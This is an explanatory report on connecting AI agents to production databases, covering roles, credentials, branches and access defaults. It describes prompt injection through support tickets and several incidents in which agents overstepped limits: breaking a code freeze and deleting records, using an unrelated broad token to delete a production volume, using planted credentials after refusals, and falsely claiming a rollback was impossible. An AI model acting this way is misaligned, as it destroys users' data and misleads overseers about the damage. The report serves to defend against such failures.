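# Giving AI agents access to production databases: read and write permissions, branches, masked copies and data policies

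## Agents, production databases and access defaults

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by itself, running commands and queries through tools. A production database is the live database that a service and its users depend on. Companies now connect agents to production databases so that coding agents can trace faults and data agents can answer questions about the business. Somebody ought to decide what the agent may read, change or copy, but often nobody does. The agent then works under the access default, which is the access it has when nobody has chosen otherwise.

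*Agentic Data Environments* (Ang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) describes most data agents today as largely read-only. Such an agent retrieves financial records and estimates last quarter's revenue, and its worst failure is usually a wrong figure. An agent that also reconciles the accounts and files the tax return changes records that other people rely on.

Take a small online shop whose database has three tables.

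| Table | Columns | What one row holds |
|---|---|---|
| customers | id, name, email, address | a person with an account |
| orders | id, customer_id, total_cents, refunded_cents, status | a purchase, and whatever the shop has paid back on it |
| support_tickets | id, customer_id, message, reply | a question or complaint in the customer's own words |

A shop has a bug that refunds some customers for their whole order when they return only one of several items. A developer opens the shop's code in a coding agent, connects the agent to the database and asks it to fix the bug.

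### How an agent runs a query

The agent works in a loop. Anthropic, in the glossary for its coding agent Claude Code, gives the steps as gathering context, taking action, verifying the results and repeating until the task is done. For the refund bug, an early step is to find the orders that went wrong, so the model writes a query in SQL, the language in which most business databases take their instructions:

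```sql
SELECT id, total_cents, refunded_cents
FROM orders
WHERE status = 'partly_returned'
  AND refunded_cents = total_cents;
```

The model produces only text, so it needs a tool, an action that the surrounding software lets it take, to reach the database. Its output names the tool and supplies the query as input. The tool connects to the database with a credential (a password, key or token that a system accepts as proof of permission), sends the query and collects the rows. The rows then go into the model's context window, the working memory that also holds the conversation, the files and the output of earlier commands. The model can use them when it writes its next step.

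The database checks the credential and the operations it permits, but not the task. *MAP* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the consequence with a server set up only to produce reports but connected with an administrator's credential. Its ordinary reporting query ran. After adversarial text was added to its context, the server issued a command to drop a table of names and email addresses. The database executed the command, and the audit log recorded an administrative operation by an authenticated account.

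The rows also enter the same context as the developer's request, so the agent may follow text in them as if it were an instruction. This is called prompt injection. In the shop, anyone who can write a support ticket can include such text for the agent to read.

### Routes to the database

The oldest route into a database is the connection string, a single line with the database's address, its name, a user name and a password. Applications usually load it from a configuration file or from the machine's settings. An agent that can read the file and run a short script can use the same line to connect.

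Command-line tools are a second way for agents to reach a database. PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source database, comes with one named psql, and many hosting companies supply their own. An agent with shell access can enter the same commands a developer would.

An MCP server is a program that offers an agent tools, such as running SQL, through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to outside systems. Each tool has a name, usually a description, and a schema for its inputs. Under the protocol's specification, the model decides when to call a tool. The specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse the call, but the protocol doesn't enforce this. Many database servers offer one general tool, typically named execute_sql, which accepts any SQL. *From SQL Generation to Tool Selection* (2026) explains that this is common because wrapping a connection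 in one query tool is the fastest way to ship a connector and doesn't require thinking beforehand about which questions people will ask.

Customers use the hosting provider's API to create, copy, restore and delete whole databases, usually with an account token instead of a database password. An agent that holds the token can delete a database without running any SQL.

An agent often has several of these routes at once, and one may give it access to another. Prisma's *MCP server* manages databases that Prisma hosts and has tools for running SQL, listing and creating connection strings, and deleting a database. Neon, another hosting provider, lets agents work through its MCP server or its command-line tool. The server includes a `get_connection_string` tool, which Neon removes in read-only mode.

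Agents can also find credentials in files on the developer's machine. Claude Code has an optional sandbox, in which the operating system restricts the agent's shell commands, but by default those commands can still read the entire computer except certain denied directories. The University of Vermont warns in its guide *Claude Code Permissions & Sandboxing* that, without further configuration, the agent's shell commands can reach authentication keys. Agents' own setup files can contain credentials too. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) cites a survey of public code on GitHub that found 24,008 secrets in MCP configuration files, 2,117 of them valid.

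An agent that can reach a powerful credential will not necessarily use it. In *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026) built a synthetic shop, gave small open-weight models accounts with limited permissions, and planted a credential with full permissions in one of the application's tables. Agents used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused them something. In most trials the agent never saw the credential, so the overall rate understates how often agents used it once they had seen it. Qwen3.5-9B saw it in 70 trials and used it in 20 of them, while another model never saw it.

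For these reasons, the useful measure is the agent's authority, meaning everything the credentials it can reach allow it to do, whether or not its task requires it. *The Vulnerability With No CVE* (Salomon, Shaked and Noga, 2026), a position paper from a security company, uses "effective authority" in nearly the same sense and treats a reliable block as reducing it. Switching off one tool barely reduces the authority of the shop's agent if the connection string is in a file next to the code.

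### Environments, roles and transactions

Software teams run the same system in several environments. Programmers try things out in the development environment, commonly on a laptop with a few rows of invented data. Before customers get a release, the team tests it in staging, which resembles production, the environment that customers use.

Separating development from production protects the production database only to the extent that their credentials are also separate. Salomon and colleagues describe three developers who had turned off the confirmation prompts in their coding agents and whose development environments also contained credentials for production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents dropped tables in production. Both were scratch tables that the developers had just made and meant to rebuild, so nobody lost anything, but the setup did not distinguish a scratch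 table from the orders table. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026), a study of web applications, reports multiple cases of an application using the same credentials in production and in its test environments. Pinto (2026), in *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases*, observed a company with a stricter arrangement. The agent had a developer's full access in development, but in production it wrote SQL that a person then ran through a read-only proxy.

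Inside one database, roles do the separating. A role is a named database account with a defined list of permitted operations. In PostgreSQL two statements make one for the refund task:

```sql
CREATE ROLE refund_reader LOGIN PASSWORD '...';
GRANT SELECT ON orders TO refund_reader;
```

An agent that logs in as refund_reader can read orders, but it gets an error if it tries to change an order or read customers. A superuser, by contrast, bypasses nearly every permission check. Giving an agent a separate role does not necessarily limit its access. On Neon, any role that a developer creates through the web console belongs to a group that can read all data, so an agent that logs in under such a role can too.

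A transaction is a group of statements that the database applies completely or not at all. A commit makes the changes permanent, and a rollback discards them. Suppose the agent corrects a refund by changing the amount in the orders table and then writing a reply in the support_tickets table. If the second statement fails, a rollback undoes the first. After a commit, the changes can't be rolled back, so the team needs a backup or a record of the old values to restore them.

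Committing at the wrong time can cause errors. In one incident Pinto describes, a system for sending marketing messages committed its queue before the next processing step had run. If that step failed, the leftover rows went out without the usual checks, and a customer could receive the same message twice. The fix was to hold the work in a savepoint, a marker inside a transaction that the database can roll back to.

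### Why defaults matter

Most people never change a default. *Do users change their settings?* (Spool, 2011) describes a research team that collected the settings files of several hundred Microsoft Word users. Fewer than 5% had changed any of the more than 150 settings. Automatic saving was off by default in that version, and the users the team interviewed assumed that Microsoft had a reason. It was off only because a programmer had filled the settings file with zeros as placeholders, which nobody replaced.

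That finding does not apply directly to databases, because programmers are the people who connect agents to them. Programmers and designers were Spool's one exception, and had often changed more than 40% of the options. More recent evidence about programmers is less direct. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) cites a study of 2,303 instruction files that developers had written for coding agents, of which only 14.8% contained anything about security. A team can set its permissions elsewhere, so the lack of security instructions in a file proves little about them.

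Ma and colleagues examined 254 public MCP servers for SQL databases and compared the privileges specified in each server's setup instructions with the operations in its code. For 207 servers (81.5%), the instructions specified more privileges than the code used. Forty-seven specified a superuser or all privileges, although 31 of those 47 only read and inserted rows. Some teams will have granted fewer privileges than the instructions specified, but developers in a hurry copy the instructions as written.

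The products themselves differ in how they set the default:

- Supabase, a hosting provider for PostgreSQL, has an MCP server whose bare address allows writes and reaches every project in the account. Two parameters in the address, read_only and project_ref, narrow it, and the addresses that Supabase generates in its dashboard come with parameters filled in.
- Neon's SQL tools connect as the database's owner unless the developer names another role.
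- The main address in Google Cloud's *Cloud SQL Admin API for MCP* offers all the tools, and a separate address offers only read operations.
- Among the database engines that Kaya and colleagues tested, the identity in the vendor's own quickstart guide was a superuser in most cases, and some engines asked for no login.

Neon and Supabase both advise customers to keep these servers away from production databases. The advice is sound, but it is only guidance in the documentation, and Supabase's bare address connects to a production project as readily as to a test one. Both companies also urge users to review each action before it runs, but recent versions of Claude Code start by default in a mode where a second model reviews most actions instead of the user.

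### Damage and disclosure

Damage means data deleted, corrupted or made unavailable. While repairing the refunds, the shop's agent might run an UPDATE that sets refunded_cents to zero and leave out the clause that limits it to the faulty orders. This would erase the shop's record of every refund it has ever paid, without exposing any data to outsiders. Kaya and colleagues open with three real cases from 2025 and 2026 in which agents deleted production databases. The data was recovered in all three.

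Disclosure means data reaching a person or system not entitled to it. Supabase gives an example of prompt injection that closely fits the shop. A customer files a ticket containing instructions to read a sensitive table and insert its contents as a reply. A staff member asks an agent to look at the ticket, the agent follows the instructions, and the customer finds other people's names and addresses in the reply. The customers table is still complete and correct. Restoring a backup would have repaired the lost refunds, but it cannot undo the disclosure.

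The distinction is old. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a standard work by Saltzer and Schroeder from 1975, discusses guarding stored information against unauthorised "use or modification" and contrasts permission to read with permission to write. Ang and colleagues draw a similar line between "state safety", protected by isolated copies, and "data safety", protected by rules on data flow. Their line is slightly different because they count an invented expense record under data safety, whereas this report counts a false row in a table as damage.

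Supabase says that prompt injection remains a threat in read-only mode, and that most people see the main risk as a model deleting or modifying their data.

### Five forms of access

The shop's developer can choose from five arrangements, some of which can be combined. For example, one agent can have both read-only access, which limits what it can change, and full read access, which determines how much it can see.

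- Write access lets the agent insert, change or delete data in the production database.
- Read-only access is access under which no statement the agent sends can change stored data.
- Full read access is permission to read every table, row and column, which in the shop takes in customers and support_tickets as well as orders.
- A branch is a separate, writable version of the database that starts from the state of its parent, usually on copy-on-write storage, which shares unchanged data between versions and writes new blocks only for changes.
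- A masked copy is a copy of the database in which altered or invented values replace the sensitive ones, such as customers' names and email addresses.

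## Why teams give agents production data

The argument for giving an agent some form of access to production data, rather than just the code and a local database of invented rows, rests on three premises: some faults exist only in live data or under live load, an agent that can't see them has to guess, and wrong guesses can do serious damage. A bad guess about a bug can lead to a release that fixes nothing, and a bad guess about a column can put a wrong revenue figure in front of the board. If all three premises hold, letting the agent see the data saves the team time and prevents mistakes, but they hold much better for some tasks than for others.

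### Faults that appear only in production

Research on failures in production predates coding agents, and its findings seem at first to conflict. *An Exploratory Study of Field Failures* (2017) classed 70% of the faults it analysed as inherently hard to detect in-house. *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures* (Yuan, Luo and colleagues, 2015) examined 198 user-reported failures in five distributed data systems and found that unit tests, which are small automated checks of individual pieces of code, could reproduce 77% of them.

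The two figures measure different things. Yuan and colleagues had the error logs, the developers' discussions and the eventual patches, so they knew which events had caused each failure and in what order. Someone who knows the events and their order can usually write the test. Finding them out is harder, and 38% of the failures needed events that typically occur only on systems that have run for a long time. *Field Testing of Software Applications* (2017), a companion to the 2017 study, had similar findings. Only two of 119 bug reports described a fault that was impossible to test in-house, and the most common obstacle was that there were too many combinations to try.

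So most of these faults could have been reproduced on a laptop, but only after somebody had learned from production what to reproduce. In 84% of the failures that Yuan and colleagues studied, the logs recorded every triggering event, although the median failure printed 824 messages to search through. The 26% of failures that were non-deterministic were harder to reproduce, because the right events in the right order did not guarantee the failure.

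Vendors make the stronger claim that some bugs can be reproduced only with production data. Upsun's *Instant data cloning was a bet. AI agents are the payoff* (2026), by Augustin Delaporte, describes a staff account, user 7, that has been through years of schema changes, feature switches and billing edge cases. The account triggers bugs that no fresh test account can reproduce, so Delaporte concludes that testing must use user 7's actual data. Upsun sells instant copies of production environments, and the post doesn't estimate how common such bugs are. Still, the mechanism is believable, since any company that has changed how it stores refunds will have some customers with odd records. But the example justifies access only to one account's rows, not to a clone containing everybody's data.

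Agents may also be increasing the need for production evidence. *Can Large Language Models Generate Observability-Aware Code?* (2026) argues that developers who haven't written or closely read their code build up "knowledge debt" and have to rely more on what the running system records when it fails.

### What an agent does without the data

An agent can find some bugs without any data. In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) planted 610 single-line faults in 144 solutions to programming puzzles. Three agents received only the puzzle's description and the source code, and could not run anything. They located between 98.2% and 99.9% of the faults. But the programs were short, with a median of 19 lines even in the hardest group, and each came with a precise statement of what it should do.

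Business databases rarely come with anything so precise. Suppose the shop gives partly returned orders the status "partly_returned", but used "partial_return" before a redesign. The schema (the list of tables, columns and data types) shows only that the status column holds text. An agent that hasn't looked at the rows will write a query that runs without error but omits every older partly returned order.

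*APEX-SQL* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) measured how much exploring a database helps models answer questions about it. Eight models received 120 questions about large, enterprise-style databases and were told which columns each question required. They were tested both with exploratory queries allowed before they settled on an answer and with permission only to run and revise a proposed answer. Exploration raised accuracy from 50.8% to 67.5% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and from 40.8% to 55.0% for GPT-5. The weakest model, GPT-4o, gained only five points, so better models do not obviously need the data less. The exploring models also received hints about what to check, which may account for part of the gain.

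An agent that seems to need data sometimes needs documentation instead. In *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (2026), Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues replaced every table and column name in 30 databases with a meaningless code. Gemini 3.1 Pro then answered 22.2% of the test questions correctly using a vocabulary of business terms. A read-only lookup that gave the table and column for each term raised its score to 87.4% without showing it any rows.

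*Inside OpenAI's in-house data agent* (Xu, Suresh and Tang, 2026) describes an agent in daily use that answers employees' questions from 70,000 datasets. It learns what a table contains from column names, past queries, experts' notes and the code that produces the table. If that context is missing or out of date, it queries the table directly. The agent can query only the data that the employee asking the question may already query. It works in a data warehouse, a store kept for analysis, so the live service's own database need not be open to it.

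### Eight incidents at one company

The most direct evidence about agents and production databases comes from Pinto, who followed Claude Code through eight database incidents in ten days. The incidents occurred in a system that had sent about 3.3 million marketing messages by WhatsApp, SMS and email.

The agent could read all 406,000 lines of code. In production it could search some logs, but the indexed ones required a browser login that it didn't have. It could inspect the cluster of machines but not restart anything or run commands inside the database. A person had to run its SQL, so the state it was checking could be gone by the time a result came back. The agent wrote 28 queries in the ten days, 25 of them for a single incident.

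Five incidents depended on concurrency, that is, on many operations running at the same moment.

| Incident | Concurrency? | Fix commits | Access the agent lacked | Reasoning error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servers ran out of memory | no | 2 | none | none |
| Summary step waited on its own lock | yes | 3 | live view of locks | none |
| Unlocking failed silently | yes | 6 | live view of locks | first guess contradicted by the code |
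| Queue saved too early | no | 2 | none | none |
| Campaign vanished from the monitor | no | 1 | none | none |
| Messages went out too slowly | yes | 0 | live throughput figures | overlooked a limit in the settings |
| One process deleted rows another was updating | yes | 5 | clear label of the environment | fixed on an old problem |
| Retry after a deadlock | yes | 3 | full deadlock report | misread what a rollback undoes |

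All five concurrency incidents began with a diagnosis or fix that was later withdrawn, either by the agent or in a later commit. In all five, the agent lacked some access. That was the only problem in the summary incident, but in the other four the agent also reasoned badly. The three incidents that didn't involve concurrency had no access gap, although the first memory fix relieved only the symptom. In total, the team shipped 22 fix commits.

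The deadlock shows how missing access and bad reasoning combine. While a transaction changes a row, the database locks that row and makes other transactions that need to change it wait. If one transaction in the shop has changed order 17 and needs to change order 18, while another has changed order 18 and needs to change order 17, neither can continue. PostgreSQL detects the deadlock, cancels one of the transactions and reports which process was waiting for which lock and which process held it. A developer can use the report to find the two pieces of code and make them take their locks in the same order.

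In Pinto's incident, the application copied this report into a fixed-length log field, which cut it off. The agent could see that process 3051747 was waiting for a lock on a certain row, but not which process held the lock. The complete report was in the database server's own log, which the agent could not access. Unable to remove the cause, the agent made the software retry after each deadlock. Its code ran a rollback between attempts, which the agent described as safe in a comment. But the rollback also discarded the transaction's earlier uncommitted work, and the next read failed. The eventual fix retried inside a savepoint, so that only the failed attempt was undone. The mistake was the agent's own, since it could have learned what a rollback does from the database library's documentation. But it would have had less reason to write a retry if it had seen the whole report.

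False starts took a long time because the agent often had to release a change to test an idea. Each release took about twelve minutes to go through the company's pipeline, and then someone had to watch live traffic to see whether the fix had worked. In the summary incident, the agent had to write a small probe and ship it to production to see what held a lock. The slow-sending incident took a long time for a different reason. The agent went through six wrong explanations over about a week before it found the real one, a cap that let a retry process take up only five campaign runs in each pass. The agent could have read the cap in a settings file from the start, but only live figures would have shown that the system was hitting it.

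It is unclear how far these findings generalise. Pinto worked at the company, directed the agent and was the only person to classify its errors. Nobody ran the same incidents with fuller access, and the agent might have made false starts even with it, because concurrency bugs are hard for anyone. About 79% of the model calls went to an open-weight DeepSeek model and 17% to Claude Opus, and Pinto did not work out which model produced which guess. A stronger model might have avoided some of the reasoning errors. Another AI coding agent wrote the first version of the software, so it may have contained more concurrency faults than usual.

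Pinto asks for a read-only, audited diagnostic interface, inside the company's existing security controls, that shows locks, running statements, query plans and the state of particular rows. Pinto expressly rejects raw database credentials. The table supports limiting access this way, since none of the five gaps was a lack of customers' names or phone numbers. For the deadlock, a longer log field would have been enough.

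### What deployed teams allow

Many teams let agents read sensitive data. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports on a survey of people building agents and interviews with 20 teams, conducted between April and November 2025. Among systems in production or pilot use, 89.7% took in information from databases and 69.0% retrieved confidential or sensitive data. At most 29 of the 86 respondents with such systems answered the question about sensitive data, so the 69.0% represents about 20 systems. Many respondents came through the researchers' own networks and events, and the field has changed a good deal since the survey.

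The interviews give more detail about how teams limited their agents. Six of the 20 teams gave their agents read-only access. In one of these teams, the agent diagnosed faults and proposed a plan, which engineers carried out. Three teams used sandboxes or simulated environments, and one of them merged its agent's code changes only after software had checked them. Another team put its own functions between the agent and the production tools. Another gave the agent the same permissions as the person using it, but reported that the agent could bypass them when tools or documents had conflicting permissions.

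Most of these measures are meant to limit damage. For privacy, Pan and colleagues found teams relying on contracts, such as one that prohibits a model provider from training on medical records, but these contracts don't reduce the amount of data the agent reads.

### What each kind of task needs

"Production data" covers several things that a team can grant separately.

| What the agent needs | What that includes | Typical tasks |
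|---|---|---|
| Schema only | table and column names, data types, notes on their meaning | writing a new feature, drafting a query, finding a fault in a calculation |
| Realistic data | invented or altered rows in realistic numbers and proportions | measuring query speed, rehearsing a change to a large table |
| Real data | actual rows, sometimes from a single account | answering business questions, correcting wrong records, reproducing a bug like user 7's |
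| Live state | current locks, running statements, throughput, full error reports | diagnosing deadlocks, race conditions and slowdowns under load |

The boundary between realistic and real data is the most debatable. Upsun is right that a test database with 50 rows cannot show how fast a query will run in production, but a million invented orders could if their values were distributed like the real ones. Invented data may not reproduce bugs that come from one account's history. Masked copies can also miss such bugs, since Delaporte concedes that scrubbing a copy too heavily removes the oddities that make it useful.

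Access to live state is separate from access to real data. A branch could give the agent every row in the database but would show none of the locks that the live service holds. Pinto found that the agent could match production's data volume locally but not its simultaneous traffic or its connections to outside systems, so the deadlocks did not appear. An agent can also examine locks without being allowed to read the customers table, although the text of a running statement may contain a customer's email address.

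An agent can need different information at different stages of a job. For the shop's refund bug, it can start with the code and the schema, which may be enough to find the faulty calculation. To list the orders that the shop refunded wrongly, it needs real rows from the orders table, but no names, addresses or support tickets. It needs to see the live locks only if the fault turns out to occur when two staff members process the same return at once.

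## Write access: the task given and the authority held

Finding the shop's refund bug takes read access at most. Correcting the records takes write access, so a developer who wants the agent to finish the job grants it. Developers who do this often feel safe because they have told the agent what to do and what to leave alone. Four deletions between July 2025 and July 2026 show that such instructions give little protection.

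### Grades of write access

Write access comes in grades, and a task rarely needs all of them.

| Grade | Example in the shop | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inserting rows | recording a new order | false or duplicate rows, though the old ones survive |
| Updating or deleting rows | correcting refunded_cents | one careless statement overwrites or removes every row |
| Changing the schema | replacing an old column with a new one | dropping a column or table removes all the data in it |
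| Deleting the database or its storage | removing the disk through the hosting provider's API | everything goes at once, sometimes with the backups |

PostgreSQL lets a team grant the first two grades separately, table by table, and can limit updates to single columns:

```sql
GRANT SELECT ON orders TO refund_agent;
GRANT UPDATE (refunded_cents) ON orders TO refund_agent;
```

An agent that logs in as refund_agent can correct refunds but can't delete an order, though it could still set every refund to zero. In PostgreSQL, the right to alter or drop a table comes with ownership and can't be granted separately. An agent that connects as the owner, as Neon's SQL tools do by default, can therefore change the schema even if its task doesn't require it. Database permissions don't affect the last grade, because the hosting provider checks only its own token.

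The damage a schema change can do is easy to underestimate. *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* (Madden, 2026) describes commands, meant for development databases, that make a database match the schema in the code and delete any data that no longer fits. When a warning stops one of these commands, the error message often includes the option that overrides it, and agents tend to use that option. In one case Madden cites, a developer's request about a single schema field led an agent to drop 87 tables, because the project's settings file pointed to the production database.

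### The task and the credentials

Salomon and colleagues call the task given to an agent its mandate, which they assemble from the user's instructions, tickets, company policy and agreed exceptions. This evidence can support an action, contradict it or leave its status unknown. In the shop, the mandate supports correcting a wrong refund and contradicts deleting the customers table. If the agent comes across duplicate orders and removes them, the request alone doesn't show whether that was allowed. Salomon and colleagues would send such a case to a person for review without treating it as a violation.

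The database checks the agent's credential, not the task it was given, so the agent's authority can extend far beyond its task even when every component works correctly. Telling the agent not to do something prevents harm only if the instruction covers the harmful action and the agent follows it.

### Instructions that the agents broke

Replit lets people build software by describing it to an agent. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded the SaaStr community for people who run software businesses, was using it to build an app. SaaStr later explained that the team had not realised the app's preview and live versions shared one database.

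After nine days of work, the app was under a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system, and Lemkin had told the agent to do nothing without permission. After some of its queries came back empty, the agent ran destructive commands against the shared database and deleted 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. When Lemkin asked about recovery, the agent wrongly replied that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database, but the rollback worked. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025) adds that Lemkin tried to impose another freeze on 20 July and the agent broke it within seconds.

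Lemkin also said he had warned the agent eleven times in capital letters. SaaStr links those warnings to the freeze, while The Register quotes the remark beside a complaint that the agent had created a database of 4,000 fictional people. Whatever the warnings were about, the agent broke an explicit freeze.

If Lemkin had accepted the false statement about recovery, the loss could have become permanent. He told Fortune (2025) that if he had known then what he knew now, he would have challenged the agent's account of the damage, but that the same things would still have happened.

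PocketOS, a small company that makes reservation software, mostly for car-rental firms, also had rules for its agent. It kept its database with Railway, a hosting provider. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, hit a credential problem while working on a routine task in the staging environment. The founder, Jer Crane, described what happened next in a post that The Daily WTF and Alvim (2026), in *Bad Vibes*, quote at length.

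The agent tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, the virtual disk on which a database keeps its files. It looked for a token that would allow this and found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web domains. The agent then sent Railway a single `volumeDelete` request with a volume's identifier. That volume held the production database, and the deletion took nine seconds.

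Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token had the broadest scope Railway offers, and the API carried out any authenticated deletion immediately. The volume's backups also vanished from Railway's interface, leaving PocketOS with a usable copy that was three months old. Railway later recovered the data, and Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's announcement of the recovery on 27 April.

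Cursor had instructed its agent not to run destructive operations. When Crane asked the agent to explain itself, it listed the safety rules it had broken, and Crane published the list as a written confession. The Daily WTF and Alvim both reject the word "confession", because a model asked to explain itself produces plausible text from whatever is in its context. The agent's answer is therefore poor evidence of why it acted. But if the rules were in its context, as The Daily WTF assumes, they did not prevent the deletion. Crane similarly called such instructions "advisory, not enforcing".

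### Mistakes that no instruction covered

In the other two cases, the agents did not defy a clear prohibition. Alexey Grigorev hosts the course platform of DataTalks.Club, a community that teaches data skills, on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. He manages it with Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud resources to match a written description. Terraform lists the real resources it controls in a state file, and the command `terraform destroy` deletes everything listed there.

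In *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, Grigorev explains how the platform disappeared on 26 February 2026. It began with a plan to move a second website into the same Terraform setup. Claude Code advised keeping the two apart, but Grigorev overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month. The deletion then happened in five steps:

1. Grigorev had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. Terraform had no record of the existing platform, so when the agent ran it, it started building a duplicate.
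2. Grigorev noticed the long list of new resources, stopped the run and told the agent to delete only the duplicates.
3. During the clean-up, Grigorev copied the old Terraform folder to the new machine and pointed the agent to it for comparison. The agent unpacked the folder and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the production platform. Grigorev did not notice.
4. The agent announced that it would switch to `terraform destroy`, since Terraform had created the resources and could remove them more cleanly. This seemed logical to Grigorev, who let it continue.
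5. Terraform deleted the production database, the network and the servers, and the database's automatic snapshots went as well.

AWS found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see and restored it 24 hours after the deletion. One table alone held 1,943,200 rows.

The instruction to delete only duplicates was correct, and the agent's announcement was consistent with it. Neither the agent nor Grigorev checked what was on the list when the command ran. Adding an instruction to protect production might have led the agent to check, but only a credential without permission to delete the production database would have made the mistake harmless. Grigorev no longer lets agents run Terraform commands.

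In July 2026, an agent running Claude Opus 5 emptied a personal website's production database with a command whose name suggests a comparison. The developer had connected the agent directly to the Supabase database and allowed it to run commands and repair the schema. *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report based on the developer's Reddit post, describes the sequence of events.

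The agent ran `prisma migrate diff`, which compares versions of a schema. Older versions of Prisma's tool can work out what a schema should look like by replaying a project's migrations, the SQL files that have changed the schema over time, in a disposable "shadow database". Madden explains that the tool wipes this database at the start of every run without asking for confirmation. The agent had supplied the production database's address as the shadow database. Prisma emptied all 22 tables and began rebuilding them from an outdated set of migrations. Two tables disappeared because those migrations had never included them.

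Within minutes the agent stopped and reported, without being asked, that it had destroyed the database. That was much better conduct than the Replit agent's, but it did not prevent the loss. The developer recovered most of the content from backups and other sources and had to rebuild the rest. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) also records that the developer had granted the agent access to production.

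Telling the agent not to delete anything probably wouldn't have helped much here, because the command doesn't mention deletion. If the agent had used a database role that didn't own the tables, the command would have failed whatever address the agent supplied.

### Two dropped tables and no loss

Salomon and colleagues describe a harder case, in which two DROP TABLE commands removed only scratch tables. A review found both commands authorised and harmless, and the company did not treat them as security incidents.

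Salomon and colleagues argue that we should examine the setup rather than the individual command. The agents could change the production schema with no further check, so a different debugging task could have led to the loss of an important table. This is their reply to the reasonable view that nothing was wrong, since nobody missed the tables and a developer with the same access might have typed the same commands.

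The security company is right about the access, but that doesn't show that the agents misbehaved. It doesn't specify whether the developers had explicitly asked the agents to drop tables in production or had only asked for help with debugging. One anonymised account is also not enough to tell how common such arrangements are, and the company has not released the records.

For a setup like this, Salomon and colleagues propose read-only access to production by default, temporary write access when a task needs it, and a separate authorisation before any schema change. These developers had turned off approvals because the interruptions slowed them down, so they might well resent the last measure. PostgreSQL offers a way to avoid some of the interruptions. It also uses the word "schema" for a named compartment of tables, and a team can give the agent a compartment of its own:

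```sql
CREATE SCHEMA scratch AUTHORIZATION debug_agent;
GRANT SELECT ON orders TO debug_agent;
```

The agent can now create and drop tables freely in `scratch`, but it gets an error if it tries to drop the `orders` table. The database enforces the distinction between scratch tables and important ones, so nobody has to approve anything.

### How far a credential can be narrowed

The scope of a credential is the set of resources and operations for which it works. Railway's *Public API* describes four levels of token.

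| Token | What it reaches | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|
| Account | everything its owner can use, in every workspace | personal scripts, local development |
| Workspace | all the resources of one workspace | automation that a team shares |
| Project | one environment in one project | deployments |
| OAuth | what a user approves on a consent screen | outside apps that act for a user |

PocketOS had an account token. Abdelwahab writes that the right scope existed but that Railway's process for creating tokens did not make the choice obvious. This is only partly convincing, because the first three levels limit where a token works but not what it can do there. The Daily WTF's writer tried creating a token and concluded that even a project token can do anything within its environment. If PocketOS had made a project token to manage its production domains, that token could also have deleted the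 production volume. A project token for staging would have protected production, but it couldn't have managed production's domains. OAuth allows finer permissions, but Railway designed it for outside apps, and PocketOS needed a token for its own command-line work.

Users may also switch to broader tokens without understanding the difference. In the Railway support forum thread *RAILWAY_API_TOKEN not Working*, a reply told jjao that the job needed an account token instead of a workspace token. The change worked, and jjao admitted not having known that the two were different. Nobody has a reason to look again at a token that is too broad, because it works normally and doesn't produce the immediate error that leads somebody to fix one that is too narrow. Railway now advises customers to choose the narrowest token that does the job.

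Railway also has an MCP server with a fixed set of tools and short-lived tokens limited to the workspaces and projects the user picks. Abdelwahab says this makes it impossible for an agent to go rogue, but that can be true only if the agent has no other way to reach Railway. The PocketOS agent found a token on disk and called the API directly, and it could have done the same with the MCP server connected.

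Some database credentials can't be restricted. Datta (2026) states in *Railway's security incident* that a Prisma Postgres credential can't be limited to certain tables or made read-only, so anyone with the connection string can read and write the whole database. A team using such a product has to keep the string from the agent, perhaps by placing a program between the agent and the database that holds the string and accepts only certain operations. Checks inside a development tool are not enough because, as Madden concedes, a process that has the string can open its own connection and run any command.

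### Separating development from production

In response to Lemkin's loss, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced automatic separation of development and production databases "to prevent this categorically" (quoted in The Stack). According to Replit's current documentation, each app has two databases. The DATABASE_URL setting has a different value in each environment, so the same code connects to the development database while the user and the agent are building, and to the production database once the user has published the app. The agent can change only the development database. For most apps, it can read production data through a read replica, an up-to-date copy that accepts no changes.

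This would have prevented the deletion at SaaStr, because the agent's destructive commands would have reached only development data. The agent can still affect production, though, because Replit applies the agent's schema changes to the production database when a user publishes an app. If the agent has removed a column in development, publishing can remove the same column and its live data. Replit flags such changes and waits for the user's approval, so the protection depends on the user reading the warning. Renaming a table is a less obvious danger, because the data is lost unless the user confirms that the change is a rename.

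Copying an app could also undo the separation. Under Replit's older system, a copy kept the original's DATABASE_URL, so two apps and their published versions could all use one database. Replit shut down those shared databases in June 2026.

Separate databases alone would not have protected PocketOS. It already had a staging environment, but it left a token that worked in production where the agent could find it. Grigorev is considering separate AWS accounts for development and production, which would separate the credentials as well as the databases. In the Supabase case, a real shadow database would have given the agent a correct address to use, but the agent could still have confused the two addresses as long as it had both.

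### The case for human error

Many engineers blame the people who configured the access in these stories. Alvim, the harshest of them, argues that Crane trusted an untrustworthy system without building the guardrails it needed, and asks why the agent could read the token file. Alvim says that running the agent under a different user account on the machine would have prevented the whole incident. The Daily WTF is milder, but it adds PocketOS to Crane's list of those at fault, which included Cursor, Railway and the backup design. Grigorev takes full blame himself.

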